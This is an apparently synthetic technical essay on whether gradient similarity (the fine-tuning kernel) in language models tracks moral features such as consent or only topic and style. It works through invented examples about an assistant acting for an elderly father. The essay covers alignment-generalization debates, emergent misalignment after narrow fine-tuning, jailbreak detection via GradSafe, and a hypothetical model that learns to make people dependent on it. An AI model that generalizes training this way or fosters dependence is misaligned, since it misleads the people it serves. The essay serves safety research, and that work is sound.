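# Whether gradient similarity in language models follows morally relevant features

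## The kernel account of fine-tuning and the question it raises

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it to turn a general language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions, declines certain requests or writes in a particular tone. The fine-tuning examples cover a small share of the situations the assistant will later encounter, so its safety depends on how the training carries over to the rest.

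Kernel accounts give a formula for that carry-over. They use the model before fine-tuning to calculate a number for each pair of inputs, which is a model-specific measure of their similarity. They predict that training on one input will change the output on the other in proportion to that number. The formula doesn't specify which features make two inputs similar. Two requests can be alike because both are about medicine, or because in both someone is about to decide a matter for a person who has not agreed. Moral features are properties of a situation that bear on how one ought to act in it, such as consent, the stakes, and who holds power over whom. Topic is what a text is about, and style is its wording, format, length and tone. If the similarity mostly follows topic and style, a model that learned good behavior from one kind of case may fail to show it in a morally identical case about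 something else.

### One small training step

A network computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model has hundreds of millions of them or far more. A training step takes an example, computes the loss (a measure of how far the output is from the target) and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) work out how such a step changes the output on another input.

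Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $f(x;\theta)$ for a single output on input $x$, $y$ for the target, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Plain gradient descent on the example $(x,y)$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y).$$

By the chain rule the gradient of the loss splits into two factors, $\chi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$. Here $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. It plays the part of an error: for the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ it is simply $f-y$. Now take a different input $x'$. If the step is small, the output on $x'$ changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the parameter change (multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up). Substituting the step gives

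$$f(x';\theta_{\text{new}})-f(x';\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,K(x',x)\,\chi(x,y),\qquad K(x',x)=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta),\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\rangle.$$

So the change on $x'$ is minus the learning rate times $K(x',x)$ times the error on $x$. The sign is negative because training reduces errors. The vector $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ is the gradient feature of $x$. The table of inner products $K$ over all pairs of inputs is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or kernel for short. The target $y$ does not appear in $K$.

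Ren (2025) shows in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the remainder the formula neglects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so the formula is accurate for one small step. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the starting kernel predicts their combined result only if gradient features stay almost fixed during training. This condition is called the kernel regime. How closely real fine-tuning meets it has to be measured. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a linearized form of fine-tuning in which the kernel stays constant. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that when language models are fine-tuned in practice, the kernel changes somewhat but its direction stays stable.

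Most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately. Malladi and colleagues explain that, early in training, Adam's updates depend roughly on just the sign of each gradient entry. The matching kernel, $\langle\nabla f(x'),\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x))\rangle$, is not symmetric, so the effect of $x$ on $x'$ can differ from the effect of $x'$ on $x$. Plain inner products are therefore a proxy for the similarity that governs most fine-tuning runs.

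Many papers instead report a cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Cosines always lie between −1 and 1 and are easier to compare across prompts, but they leave out the lengths, which the kernel formula includes. Suppose the training example has a gradient feature of length 2. A test input with cosine 0.9 and length 1 then has a kernel entry of 1.8, and a test input with cosine 0.4 and length 10 has an entry of 8. Training on the example moves the output on the second input more than four times as far, even though its cosine is smaller.

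### Four situations

A woman might use an AI assistant to manage her elderly father's affairs. She asks it to switch his blood-pressure drug or to move his savings into a bond fund, and in each case he has either agreed to the change or knows nothing about it. This gives four situations, a medical and a financial decision, each with and without the consent of the person it affects. The assistant should go ahead if he has agreed, and otherwise wait until someone has asked him.

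Let the output $f$ be the log-odds of going ahead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of going ahead to the probability of holding off. Suppose $f$ starts at 0 in all four situations, so the two choices are equally likely. A developer trains the model for one step on a single example, the medical request without consent, with "hold off" as the target. Under the usual loss for a two-way choice, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output in each situation changes by −0.05 times the kernel entry for that situation and the training example.

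The kernel entries in the table are invented. Every pair gets 1 point because both items are requests to an assistant. The topic-heavy kernel adds 6 points if the two share a topic and 2 if they share a consent status. The consent-heavy kernel swaps these two values.

| Situation | Entry, topic-heavy | Change in log-odds | Entry, consent-heavy | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no consent (trained on) | 9 | −0.45 | 9 | −0.45 |
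| Medical, consent | 7 | −0.35 | 3 | −0.15 |
| Financial, no consent | 3 | −0.15 | 7 | −0.35 |
| Financial, consent | 1 | −0.05 | 1 | −0.05 |

With the topic-heavy kernel, the assistant becomes reluctant to change a drug that the father himself wants changed, and only slightly more careful with savings he does not know anyone is moving. With the consent-heavy kernel, most of the added caution applies to requests made without his consent. A developer who checked only medical requests without consent would see the same −0.45 with either kernel. The natural fix is to add the medical request with consent to the training data, with "go ahead" as the target. This creates a contrast pair, two examples alike in topic and style that differ in one moral feature and call for different responses. How fast the model learns from such a pair again depends on the kernel.

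### Why the response matters

A real language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. Ren therefore makes $K$ a matrix for each pair of inputs, with one row and one column per token. The one-step change in log-probabilities on $x'$ is then a product of three factors. The first depends on the current prediction for $x'$ and re-centers the change. The second is the kernel, which Ren interprets as a "model-specific similarity". The third is the gap between prediction and target on the training example, $\mathbf p(x)-\mathbf e_y$, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere. Longer responses are harder to analyze because each token after the first has a different input, the prompt plus everything written so far. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper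 on models that refuse too much, uses the same decomposition and avoids this problem by analyzing only the first token.

Gradient features need to be distinguished from loss gradients because loss gradients include the gap term. A loss gradient is the derivative of the training loss on a prompt and a given response. Suppose the model gives "go ahead" a probability of 0.9 on the medical request without consent, and "hold off" 0.1. With "hold off" as the target, the gap is (0.9, −0.9). With "go ahead" as the target, it is (−0.1, 0.1). The prompt and its gradient features are the same in both cases, but the two loss gradients point in exactly opposite directions and one is nine times as long as the other. Comparing loss gradients between prompts therefore mixes differences in the prompts with differences in the responses and in the model's current errors.

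*GradSafe* (2024), a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, shows the dependence in practice. It pairs every prompt with the response "Sure", takes the loss gradient on a selected set of parameters, and flags the prompt as unsafe if the gradient's average cosine with a reference built from unsafe prompts is high enough. Fixing the response removes one source of variation but does not remove the error. A safety-trained model presumably gives "Sure" a low probability after a harmful request, so the cosine could partly reflect this trained tendency to refuse.

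### Influence scores

An influence score is an estimate from gradients of how much a training example changes a chosen behavior. The plain version, TracIn, comes from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They begin with an ideal quantity. Follow the loss on a test example $z'$ through the whole of training, and credit each fall or rise to the training example in use at that step; summed over all training examples, the credits equal the total drop in loss on $z'$. Following every step is impractical, so the working version replaces each drop with its first-order estimate and evaluates it at saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

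$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i).$$

If the score is positive, $z$ is called a proponent of $z'$, an example that lowers the loss on $z'$; if it is negative, $z$ is called an opponent, which raises that loss. On a network of 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the first-order estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss per step. This supports the approximation, but it is weaker evidence for language models, which are thousands of times larger. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

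If the starting model (the model just before the fine-tuning under study) is the only checkpoint and there is a single output, the TracIn score is the product of the learning rate, the kernel entry and the errors on both examples. Garima and colleagues point out that the score also makes sense for an example that was never in the training data, as an estimate of what training on it would have done. Predicting a fine-tuning run before it starts requires such an estimate. They also looked at the opponents of a given test image in a set of digits, and these seemed by eye to resemble it pixel for pixel. That fits the formula, because similar images with different labels have a large kernel entry and errors of opposite sign. Under the topic-heavy kernel above, the strongest opponent of "hold off" on the medical request without consent is "go ahead" on the medical request with consent.

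The other common score corrects the inner product for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more and the model then trained to completion again. Their answer is

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=-\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta),$$

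where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Here a negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. The Hessian records how strongly the other examples resist a move in each direction. Its inverse shrinks directions in which the training loss rises steeply and stretches directions in which hardly any other example objects. In a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving the Hessian out made every training image with the same label as the test image look helpful. With the Hessian in place, many of those images turned out to be harmful.

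This correction could matter a lot for consent. If topic accounts for most of the variation among gradients in the training data, the loss probably curves most steeply along topic directions, and the inverse Hessian would shrink them. The corrected score might then group the two requests without consent, whereas the plain inner product groups the two medical requests. Both rankings would be valid, because the plain score describes the next training step and the corrected one describes where training would eventually settle. Koh and Liang assume in their derivation that the loss is strictly convex (has a single lowest point) and that the parameters are already at that minimum, though they find the scores still informative when these conditions fail. Garima and colleagues object that deep networks rarely train to such a point. They add that a score based on removing one example underrates near-duplicates,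 since deleting one copy changes little while the other remains.

### Three readings of the claim

A kernel can be said to follow consent if its raw similarities group requests by consent. Each request without consent would then have a larger kernel entry with the other request without consent than with the consented request on the same topic. This is true of the consent-heavy kernel but not of the topic-heavy kernel. Such grouping is easy to measure but also easy to misread, because if the requests without consent in a test set also happen to be curt, a kernel that groups texts by tone will appear to group them by consent.

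A weaker claim is that consent can be read out of the gradient features. To test this, a researcher labels many situations, trains a simple classifier on their gradient features, and checks whether it recognizes missing consent on topics absent from its training. The topic-heavy kernel passes this test perfectly, because its 2 points for consent correspond to a small component along a separate direction in the gradient features. A classifier with the right labels will find that direction, but ordinary fine-tuning receives no labels identifying which direction matters.

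Safety requires consent to carry enough weight for ordinary fine-tuning to use it, with the data, learning rates and numbers of steps that developers choose. This is a matter of degree. Even in the topic-heavy case, a single step lowered the log-odds by 0.15 for the financial request without consent and by only 0.05 for the one with it, so a little of the distinction transferred to the new topic. The log-odds for the wrong medical request changed much more. Readout alone cannot show that the weight is sufficient. Sorting in a well-controlled test set is better evidence, but it still leaves out the training data and the errors.

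### Whose kernel

A kernel describes one model at one point in its training. When Garima and colleagues ranked suspect labels in a set of small photographs, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs using the 30th checkpoint of their network and more mislabelled trucks using the 150th, presumably because the network learned the classes at different times.

For language models, the stage of training matters even more. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, most of it written by humans. A safety-trained model has also been trained on how to treat harmful requests, among other things. Someone may then fine-tune the safety-trained model again, for a new purpose or out of carelessness, which can cause emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Most measurements of gradients on harmful requests come from models with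 safety training. If harmful and harmless requests separate in those models, the refusal examples may have produced the separation, so the finding is little evidence of whether training on human text alone would have produced it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) is an exception, because it applies Hessian-corrected scores to pretrained models. However, those models are smaller than the assistant model whose answers it traces, and influence patterns vary significantly with model size.

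### Two expectations

There are serious reasons to expect moral features to strongly affect gradient similarity. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that models learn human values almost as a by-product of training, because the training text is full of people discussing them. He notes that language models already judge situations as ethical or unethical about as well as people do. He also notes that reward models, which score responses during training, often consist of a small network or even one linear layer on top of a language model's internal states. This suggests that those states already contain the distinctions reward models need, in simple form. He adds that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about, and that a system unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad.

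The point about reward models is better evidence that a feature can be read out than that it has much weight in fine-tuning. A linear layer trained on many human preferences is close to the labelled classifier described above, and a feature can be easy to extract but have little effect on fine-tuning. Millidge does not claim that good judgment is enough. He accepts that a model optimized directly against a reward model may find the reward model's errors, and he says he does not fully understand how training instills values in the parts of a system that act without planning.

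Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects the opposite, that capabilities will generalize further than alignment. He predicts that a system will at some point become competent far outside its training, which he calls a "sharp left turn", and that the good behavior its developers saw earlier will not carry over. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because the same logic underlies them all, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward those of its developers. His analogy is natural selection, which favored humans who left descendants but produced humans who enjoy sex and invented condoms. He regards good answers to moral questions as weak evidence either way, which discounts in advance much of the evidence Millidge relies on.

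*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay written at the company Goodfire AI, applies the argument to a case closer to ordinary fine-tuning. A model that has learned a false rule about logarithms will eventually get evidence of the mistake, because code that depends on the answer breaks. A model that has learned a preference for making people dependent on it, along with the kindness its trainers intended, gets no such evidence. The same would hold in the example of the father's savings. If training on medical requests spread by topic, the assistant would get no sign that it had learned the wrong lesson.

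In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the evolutionary analogy because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while a network keeps what it learns throughout training. He expects that training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. This is the kernel account in everyday words, and it is reassuring only if "similar" refers to morally relevant features, such as a lack of consent, rather than to topics, such as medicine. Measurements of the kernel can test this directly, and finding that consent strongly affects gradient similarity in a pretrained model would be good evidence for Millidge's view. The measurements would tell us less about Soares's prediction, which concerns a system that has changed so much from its starting point that a formula for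 small steps no longer applies. If the kernel turned out to follow topic, values would generalize poorly for a more ordinary reason than the one Soares gives, and without any leap in capability.

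## What the theory predicts when topic outweighs a moral feature

The worked example above covered one training step on one request, but developers train for many steps and can add examples. In the kernel regime, where gradient features stay almost fixed, an exact formula gives the outcome of a whole training run. It implies that a model whose gradient similarity mostly follows topic can still learn to respect consent, and to do so on a new topic. This requires contrast pairs, enough training, and a kernel to which consent contributes in the same way for every topic.

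### From one step to a whole run

Suppose there are $m$ training examples. Let $K$ now be the $m\times m$ matrix of kernel entries among them, and let $r$ be the vector of their targets minus the starting model's outputs. With fixed gradient features, outputs change linearly with the parameters, so fitting the data means finding a parameter change $\Delta$ with $J\Delta=r$, where the rows of $J$ are the gradient features of the training examples.

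A large model has far more parameters than fine-tuning examples, so many different changes fit the data. Gradient descent picks the shortest one, as Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, note for the linear case. Every step is a combination of the training examples' gradient features, so the parameters never move in a direction that the data do not call for. The shortest solution is $\Delta=J^{\top}K^{-1}r$. Taking its inner product with the gradient feature of a new input $x'$ gives the kernel regression solution,

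$$f_\infty(x')=f_0(x')+k(x')^{\top}K^{-1}r,$$

where $k(x')$ lists the kernel entries between $x'$ and each training example. The new input shifts by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The weights, $K^{-1}r$, take account of how much the examples already influence one another, which the one-step formula ignores.

The route to this end point depends on the eigenvectors of $K$. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training examples that $K$ stretches without changing its shape, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor of the stretch. Under squared loss and plain gradient descent with small steps, the part of the error that lies along an eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, with $t$ the learning rate times the number of steps. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes half the time. At time $t$ the output is

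$$f_t(x')=f_0(x')+k(x')^{\top}K^{-1}\left(I-e^{-Kt}\right)r.$$

Awasthi and colleagues prove a related result for non-linear models that stay near their starting point. The error on the training examples falls at least exponentially, at a guaranteed rate proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. Adam would change these speeds because it rescales each parameter's step. There is some evidence that the eigenvalues matter for language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* reports a strong correlation between the eigenvalues and how well a model adapts when the linear approximation is good.

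### Alignment with a label

A researcher who wants one number for how well a kernel suits a distinction can use kernel-target alignment, which Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2001), in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, introduced as a measure of agreement between a kernel and a learning task. Give each of $n$ inputs a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, say for missing and present consent. With $K$ as the table for all $n$ inputs, the alignment is

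$$A(K,y)=\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{n\,\|K\|_F}.$$

The numerator adds the entries for pairs with the same label and subtracts the entries for pairs with different labels. The Frobenius norm $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Alignment reaches 1 when the kernel contains only the labelled distinction.

The four situations from the father's affairs make a small test case. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let the similarity of any two situations be 0.1, plus 0.7 if they share a topic, plus 0.2 if they share a consent status, so that each has similarity 1 with itself. With the medical pair first and the request without consent first in each pair, the table is

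$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.3&0.1\\0.8&1&0.1&0.3\\0.3&0.1&1&0.8\\0.1&0.3&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its Frobenius norm is 2.64. The alignment is 0.53 for topic (numerator 5.6) and 0.15 for consent (numerator 1.6).

These values understate how well the kernel suits both distinctions. Every pair of situations has some similarity, so the largest pattern in the table gives all four situations the same value. This pattern inflates the norm without separating them. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) recommends subtracting the mean gradient feature first, and warns that uncentered alignment does not correlate well with performance. After centering, topic has an alignment of 0.96 and consent 0.27. The ratio between them is still 3.5, but uncentered scores could easily mislead a researcher comparing two models, since the scores might differ only because one model has a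 larger shared component.

Most real requests probably involve no breach of consent, and such unequal class sizes cause a related problem. *Feature subset selection for kernel SVM classification via mixed-integer optimization* (2022) uses a version that divides each label by the size of its class. The numerator is then the squared distance between the two classes' average gradient features, which here is 1.4 for topic and 0.4 for consent.

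Even a well-centered alignment score doesn't show how the target is spread across eigenvectors. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) describes alignment as an aggregate and instead tracks how much of the target lies along each eigenvector. The difference hardly matters in the four situations, because topic and consent are each exactly one eigenvector. Among thousands of real prompts, consent would probably be spread over many. Ordinary fine-tuning might quickly learn the part of consent that lies along some eigenvectors and barely change the rest, and two kernels with the same alignment could differ in how large each part is.

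### One example, then a contrast pair

Suppose a model outputs a caution score, where 0 means going ahead and 1 means holding off, and it starts at 0 in all four situations. A developer trains it on the medical request without consent until the score there is 1. With one training example, kernel regression predicts that each situation's score will equal its similarity to that example. The score rises to 0.8 for the medical request with consent, 0.3 for the financial request without consent, and 0.1 for the financial request with consent. Longer training does not correct these scores, because the example fits both caution about missing consent and caution about medicine.

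Now the developer adds the medical request with consent, with a target of 0. The two training examples have the kernel table

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

The financial request without consent therefore ends at $0.3\times2.78-0.1\times2.22=0.61$, and the one with consent at $0.1\times2.78-0.3\times2.22=-0.39$. The gap between them is 1, the same as between the two medical targets. The consent distinction transfers fully to a topic absent from the training data, even though topic outweighs consent by 3.5 to 1 in the kernel.

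The transfer takes time. The table for the pair has two eigenvectors, and the target (1, 0) is the sum of half of each. The first, (1, 1), moves both medical requests together and has an eigenvalue of 1.8. The second, (1, −1), moves them apart and has an eigenvalue of 0.2, so the model learns the consent difference nine times more slowly than the general caution about medicine.

| Situation | One example, at convergence | Contrast pair, time 1 | Contrast pair, at convergence |
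|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no consent | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Medical, consent | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Financial, no consent | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Financial, consent | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.39 |

At time 1, the model has learned 83% of the shared pattern and 18% of the difference. The medical request with consent is at 0.33, even though the developer is training the model to go ahead with it. A developer who stopped here might conclude that the contrast example had failed. The model reaches 90% on the shared pattern at time 1.3, but doesn't reach 90% on the difference until time 11.5.

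Penalizing parameter movement weakens the slow pattern much as stopping early does. Fine-tuned models usually stay near their starting point, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* makes this tendency explicit as such a penalty. A penalty of strength $\rho$ replaces $K^{-1}$ in the solution with $(K+\rho I)^{-1}$. With $\rho=0.2$, the model keeps 90% of the shared pattern but only half of the difference, so the medical requests end at 0.70 and 0.20 and the financial ones at 0.35 and −0.15. Gentle fine-tuning, which developers may choose because it seems safer, can preserve most of the shared pattern while weakening the difference.

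The scores on the new topic are also off. The financial request without consent ends at 0.61, well short of 1, and the one with consent falls below its starting value. Only 22% of the shared caution reaches finance, so the two scores center on a lower average there. If the assistant held off only when the score was above 0.7, it would move the savings without asking, despite having fully learned the distinction between requests with and without consent.

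### When the difference does not carry over

The full transfer depends on the invented kernel being additive. Missing consent adds the same component to the gradient features of medical and financial requests. Subtracting one financial score from the other therefore cancels everything due to topic and leaves a gap equal to the medical one at every moment of training.

Suppose instead that shared consent status adds 0.2 to the similarity only when the topic is also the same. The kernel table for the medical pair and both medical learning curves are unchanged. But each financial request now has a similarity of 0.1 to both training examples, so both financial requests shift by 0.06, with no gap between them. The model has learned a rule about consent to medical changes, but nothing about consent in general. Tests on medical requests alone would give the same results for both models.

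A real kernel presumably gives consent some weight $c$ across all topics and some extra weight $s$ within a single topic. The share of the medical gap that reaches finance is $c/(c+s)$. With $c=0.05$ and $s=0.15$, the share is 25%, regardless of how long the developer trains or how many medical pairs of this kind are in the data. Training on one pair from each of $T$ topics raises the share on a new topic to $cT/(cT+s)$, which is 50% for three topics and 75% for nine. More medical pairs would help only with a different obstacle, the part of each gradient feature that comes from the wording of a single prompt.

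A researcher can also measure the share $c/(c+s)$ by subtracting the gradient feature of the medical request with consent from that of the request without it, doing the same for the financial pair, and taking the cosine between the two differences. In this example, the cosine equals the transferred share. It is 1 for the additive kernel and 0 when consent counts only within a topic. Raw similarity and alignment can be low for consent even when this cosine is high, so they are poor predictors of whether contrast training will transfer to another topic.

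*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) studies how kernel models handle combinations of categorical components, such as a topic and a consent status, that were absent from training. It traces a model's generalization partly to the statistics of its data set. It also finds that if the inputs to a neural network with random weights have compositional structure, the outputs do too. This last result is mildly encouraging for the additive form, but consent rarely appears in text as a separate component. "He knows about it" can mean that the father agreed or that he objected, and the reader must work out which from the rest of the conversation. Whether a pretrained model computes consent in the same way for drugs and bonds has to be tested.

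### How much must change elsewhere

The invented example has only two cases outside the training topic, but Awasthi and colleagues ask how much a model's output must change across a whole population of other inputs when a developer fine-tunes it on a few examples. They call this unwanted change spillover and define it as half the average squared change in output over that population.

Their key quantity is the tangent-space overlap. Take the fine-tuning tangent space $T$, which contains every combination of the fine-tuning examples' gradient features. For each direction $v$ of length 1 in $T$, consider how strongly a step along $v$ would change the outputs on the evaluation population. The overlap $\gamma$ comes from the direction with the weakest effect. For a single output,

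$$\gamma^2=\min_{v\in T,\ \|v\|=1}\ \mathbb E_{x}\,\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),v\rangle^2.$$

Under squared loss, and with the usual scaling factor set to 1, their theorem gives the lower bound

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\,\big\|f(x;\hat\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)\big\|^2\ \ge\ c'\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the fine-tuned parameters, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a parameter change, and $c'$ is a constant. The theorem assumes that gradient features vary smoothly and that the required change $r$ is small enough for the model to stay in the kernel regime.

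The proof uses the fact that parameters stay close to their starting point in that regime to show that other outputs must change, whereas theorists normally use it to prove that training succeeds. To fit the new targets, the outputs on the fine-tuning examples must move by $\|r\|$. A parameter change of length 1 moves them by at most about $\sigma_{\max}$, so the parameters must travel a distance of at least about $\|r\|/\sigma_{\max}$. Nearly all of that movement lies inside $T$, because the gradient features rotate only a little during training. Inside $T$, every step of length 1 changes the evaluation outputs by a root-mean-square average of at least $\gamma$. The last part of the proof shows that the model's curvature is too small to cancel this change.

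In the four situations, training on the single medical example gives $\gamma^2=0.05$ when the two financial requests are the evaluation population. The average squared change is also 0.05, so the bound is exact in this linear case. Adding the contrast example lowers $\gamma^2$ slightly, to 0.044, and lowers the guaranteed average squared change to 0.025. The actual change is 0.26, about ten times the guaranteed value. This gap illustrates a limit acknowledged by Awasthi and colleagues: the bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. More examples add more directions to $T$, and a single direction with little effect on the evaluation population is enough to make $\gamma$ small. For a safety-training set with thousands of examples, the guaranteed change may be close to zero.

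Experiments on synthetic data tested the idea with a linear model, a two-layer network, and a model with one attention layer followed by a small network. Each model was trained on inputs from two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned on a few inputs from A with changed labels. Spillover was the resulting change on B. In one set of experiments, A and B each lay near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the number of directions they shared varied. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in the attention model rose from 0.006 with no shared directions to 0.149 with all six shared. In the linear model it rose from 0.003 to 0.156. A penalty on parameter movement made the attention model change less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

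In another set of experiments, both populations had the same mean, but B was spread out so that its points lay farther from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover rose, whereas it should have fallen if closeness in input space explained it. This is a fair refutation of plain distance as an explanation, but the result follows partly from the setup. In a linear model the change in output is proportional to the size of the input, so scaling up the inputs must enlarge it. The gradient feature of a linear model is also the input itself, so inner products between inputs would have predicted the linear results well. The experiments therefore don't show that gradient similarity differs from surface similarity, which is the question for topic and consent.

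Awasthi and colleagues suggest that their theorem plausibly explains emergent misalignment, and say that confirming this for real language models needs more detailed study. In related work on language models, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures how much a fine-tuning update projects onto the parameter directions to which a model's safety training is most sensitive. Calculating this score requires no test set of harmful behavior. When all parameters were trainable, the score separated truly harmless data sets from both harmful ones and ones that only looked harmless.

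Neither quantity identifies the situations in which behavior changes. Spillover is an average of squares, so it would be the same if the shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 on the two financial requests were swapped. The same spillover could therefore describe an assistant that is warier of moving money without the father's knowledge or one that is warier of moving it with his blessing. A developer would need the individual kernel entries to predict which assistant training will produce.

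### Models that output word probabilities

Kernel regression assumes a numerical output and a squared loss, whereas language models output token probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the three-factor formula given earlier for a single token to whole responses. For a training prompt and response $\chi_u$ and an observed prompt and response $\chi_o$, the change in the log-probabilities at position $m$ of the observed response is

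$$[\Delta\log\pi(\chi_o)]_m\approx-\eta\sum_{l}\,[\mathcal A(\chi_o)]_m\,[\mathcal K(\chi_o,\chi_u)]_l\,[\mathcal G(\chi_u)]_l,$$

with a sum over the tokens $l$ of the training response. $\mathcal K$ and $\mathcal G$ are the kernel and the gap term as before. The re-centering factor, $\mathcal A=I-\mathbf 1\pi^{\top}$, subtracts from the changes in raw scores their probability-weighted average.

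The factor $\mathcal A$ makes the visible effect of training depend on what the model already predicts. If training slightly raises the raw score of "hold off", the log-probability of going ahead falls by a tenth of that increase when the model gave going ahead a 90% probability, and by nine tenths when it gave it 10%. A test that measures only whether the assistant still goes ahead can therefore miss a sizable influence on cases where going ahead was already very likely.

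The gap term changes the course of contrast training. In the example with the invented kernel, now with the log-odds of holding off as the output, a starting model might hold off with probability 0.1 on both medical requests. Its error is then 0.9 on the request without consent but only 0.1 on the request with consent, which it already handles correctly. At the start of training, the log-odds rise at a rate of 0.82 for the request without consent and 0.62 for the one with consent. The model therefore becomes more cautious about a request on which it is being trained to go ahead, until the error on that request reaches four fifths of the other error. Contrast examples that the model already gets right thus have little effect until the model starts to get them wrong. The end point is also less definite than in kernel regression, because log-odds can keep growing as the errors approach zero.

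Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two standard preference data sets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many alternative responses to see which moved together. These included paraphrases, answers to other questions and scrambled words. Paraphrases of the training response, and even unrelated English sentences, became more likely at first and then less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise to similarity to the training responses. They attribute the fall to the constraint that probabilities sum to one, so other responses become less likely as the trained response becomes more likely. Scrambled words became less likely from the start. Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, which may be why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another.

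Preference training adds a response for the model to avoid. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and the formula gains a second kernel term with the opposite sign. Ren and Sutherland show that pushing down a response can cause what they call squeezing, in which most of the probability it loses goes to the output that was already most likely. The effect is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. In their DPO runs, the log-probability of the most likely continuation rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), while the preferred responses also lost probability. Training the assistant not to move the savings may therefore strengthen its most likely alternative, which may not be asking the father. They reduced the effect by training on both responses before applying DPO. After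 four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge chose the resulting model over the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

Ren and Sutherland's analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. The analysis does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses, though Ren later extended it to GRPO, one such method. Calculating the full kernel would have required too much computation even for these small models, so Ren and Sutherland estimated its strength from changes in the outputs.

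In one of those estimates, ChatGPT paraphrased responses in two ways, either keeping the meaning and changing the format or keeping the format and changing the meaning. The fine-tuned models treated all the ChatGPT-written responses as very similar, however much their meanings differed. Training on a paraphrase that kept the original's meaning raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts more than that of the original. This is evidence that authorship can outweigh meaning in how training on one text affects others, at least among responses and in models of this size. The experiment did not vary stakes, consent or power, but it suggests a practical difficulty for contrast pairs. If a developer uses one model to write every response, both halves of each pair will share a style. In the worked example, that would add to the similarity between them, and the model would learn the shared pattern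 even faster, while the eigenvalue for the consent difference would stay at 0.2.

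## How far real fine-tuning follows the kernel account

The formulas for whole training runs apply only in the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues ran the main test of whether real fine-tuning stays in that regime, and several later papers build on their test.

### Fourteen classification tasks

That test used RoBERTa-base, a pretrained network of 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. Malladi and colleagues turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. For film reviews, they added "It was ___" after the review and used the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as its outputs. For each task, they drew five small training sets, with 16 or 64 examples per label, and compared real fine-tuning with kernel regression on the starting model's gradient features.

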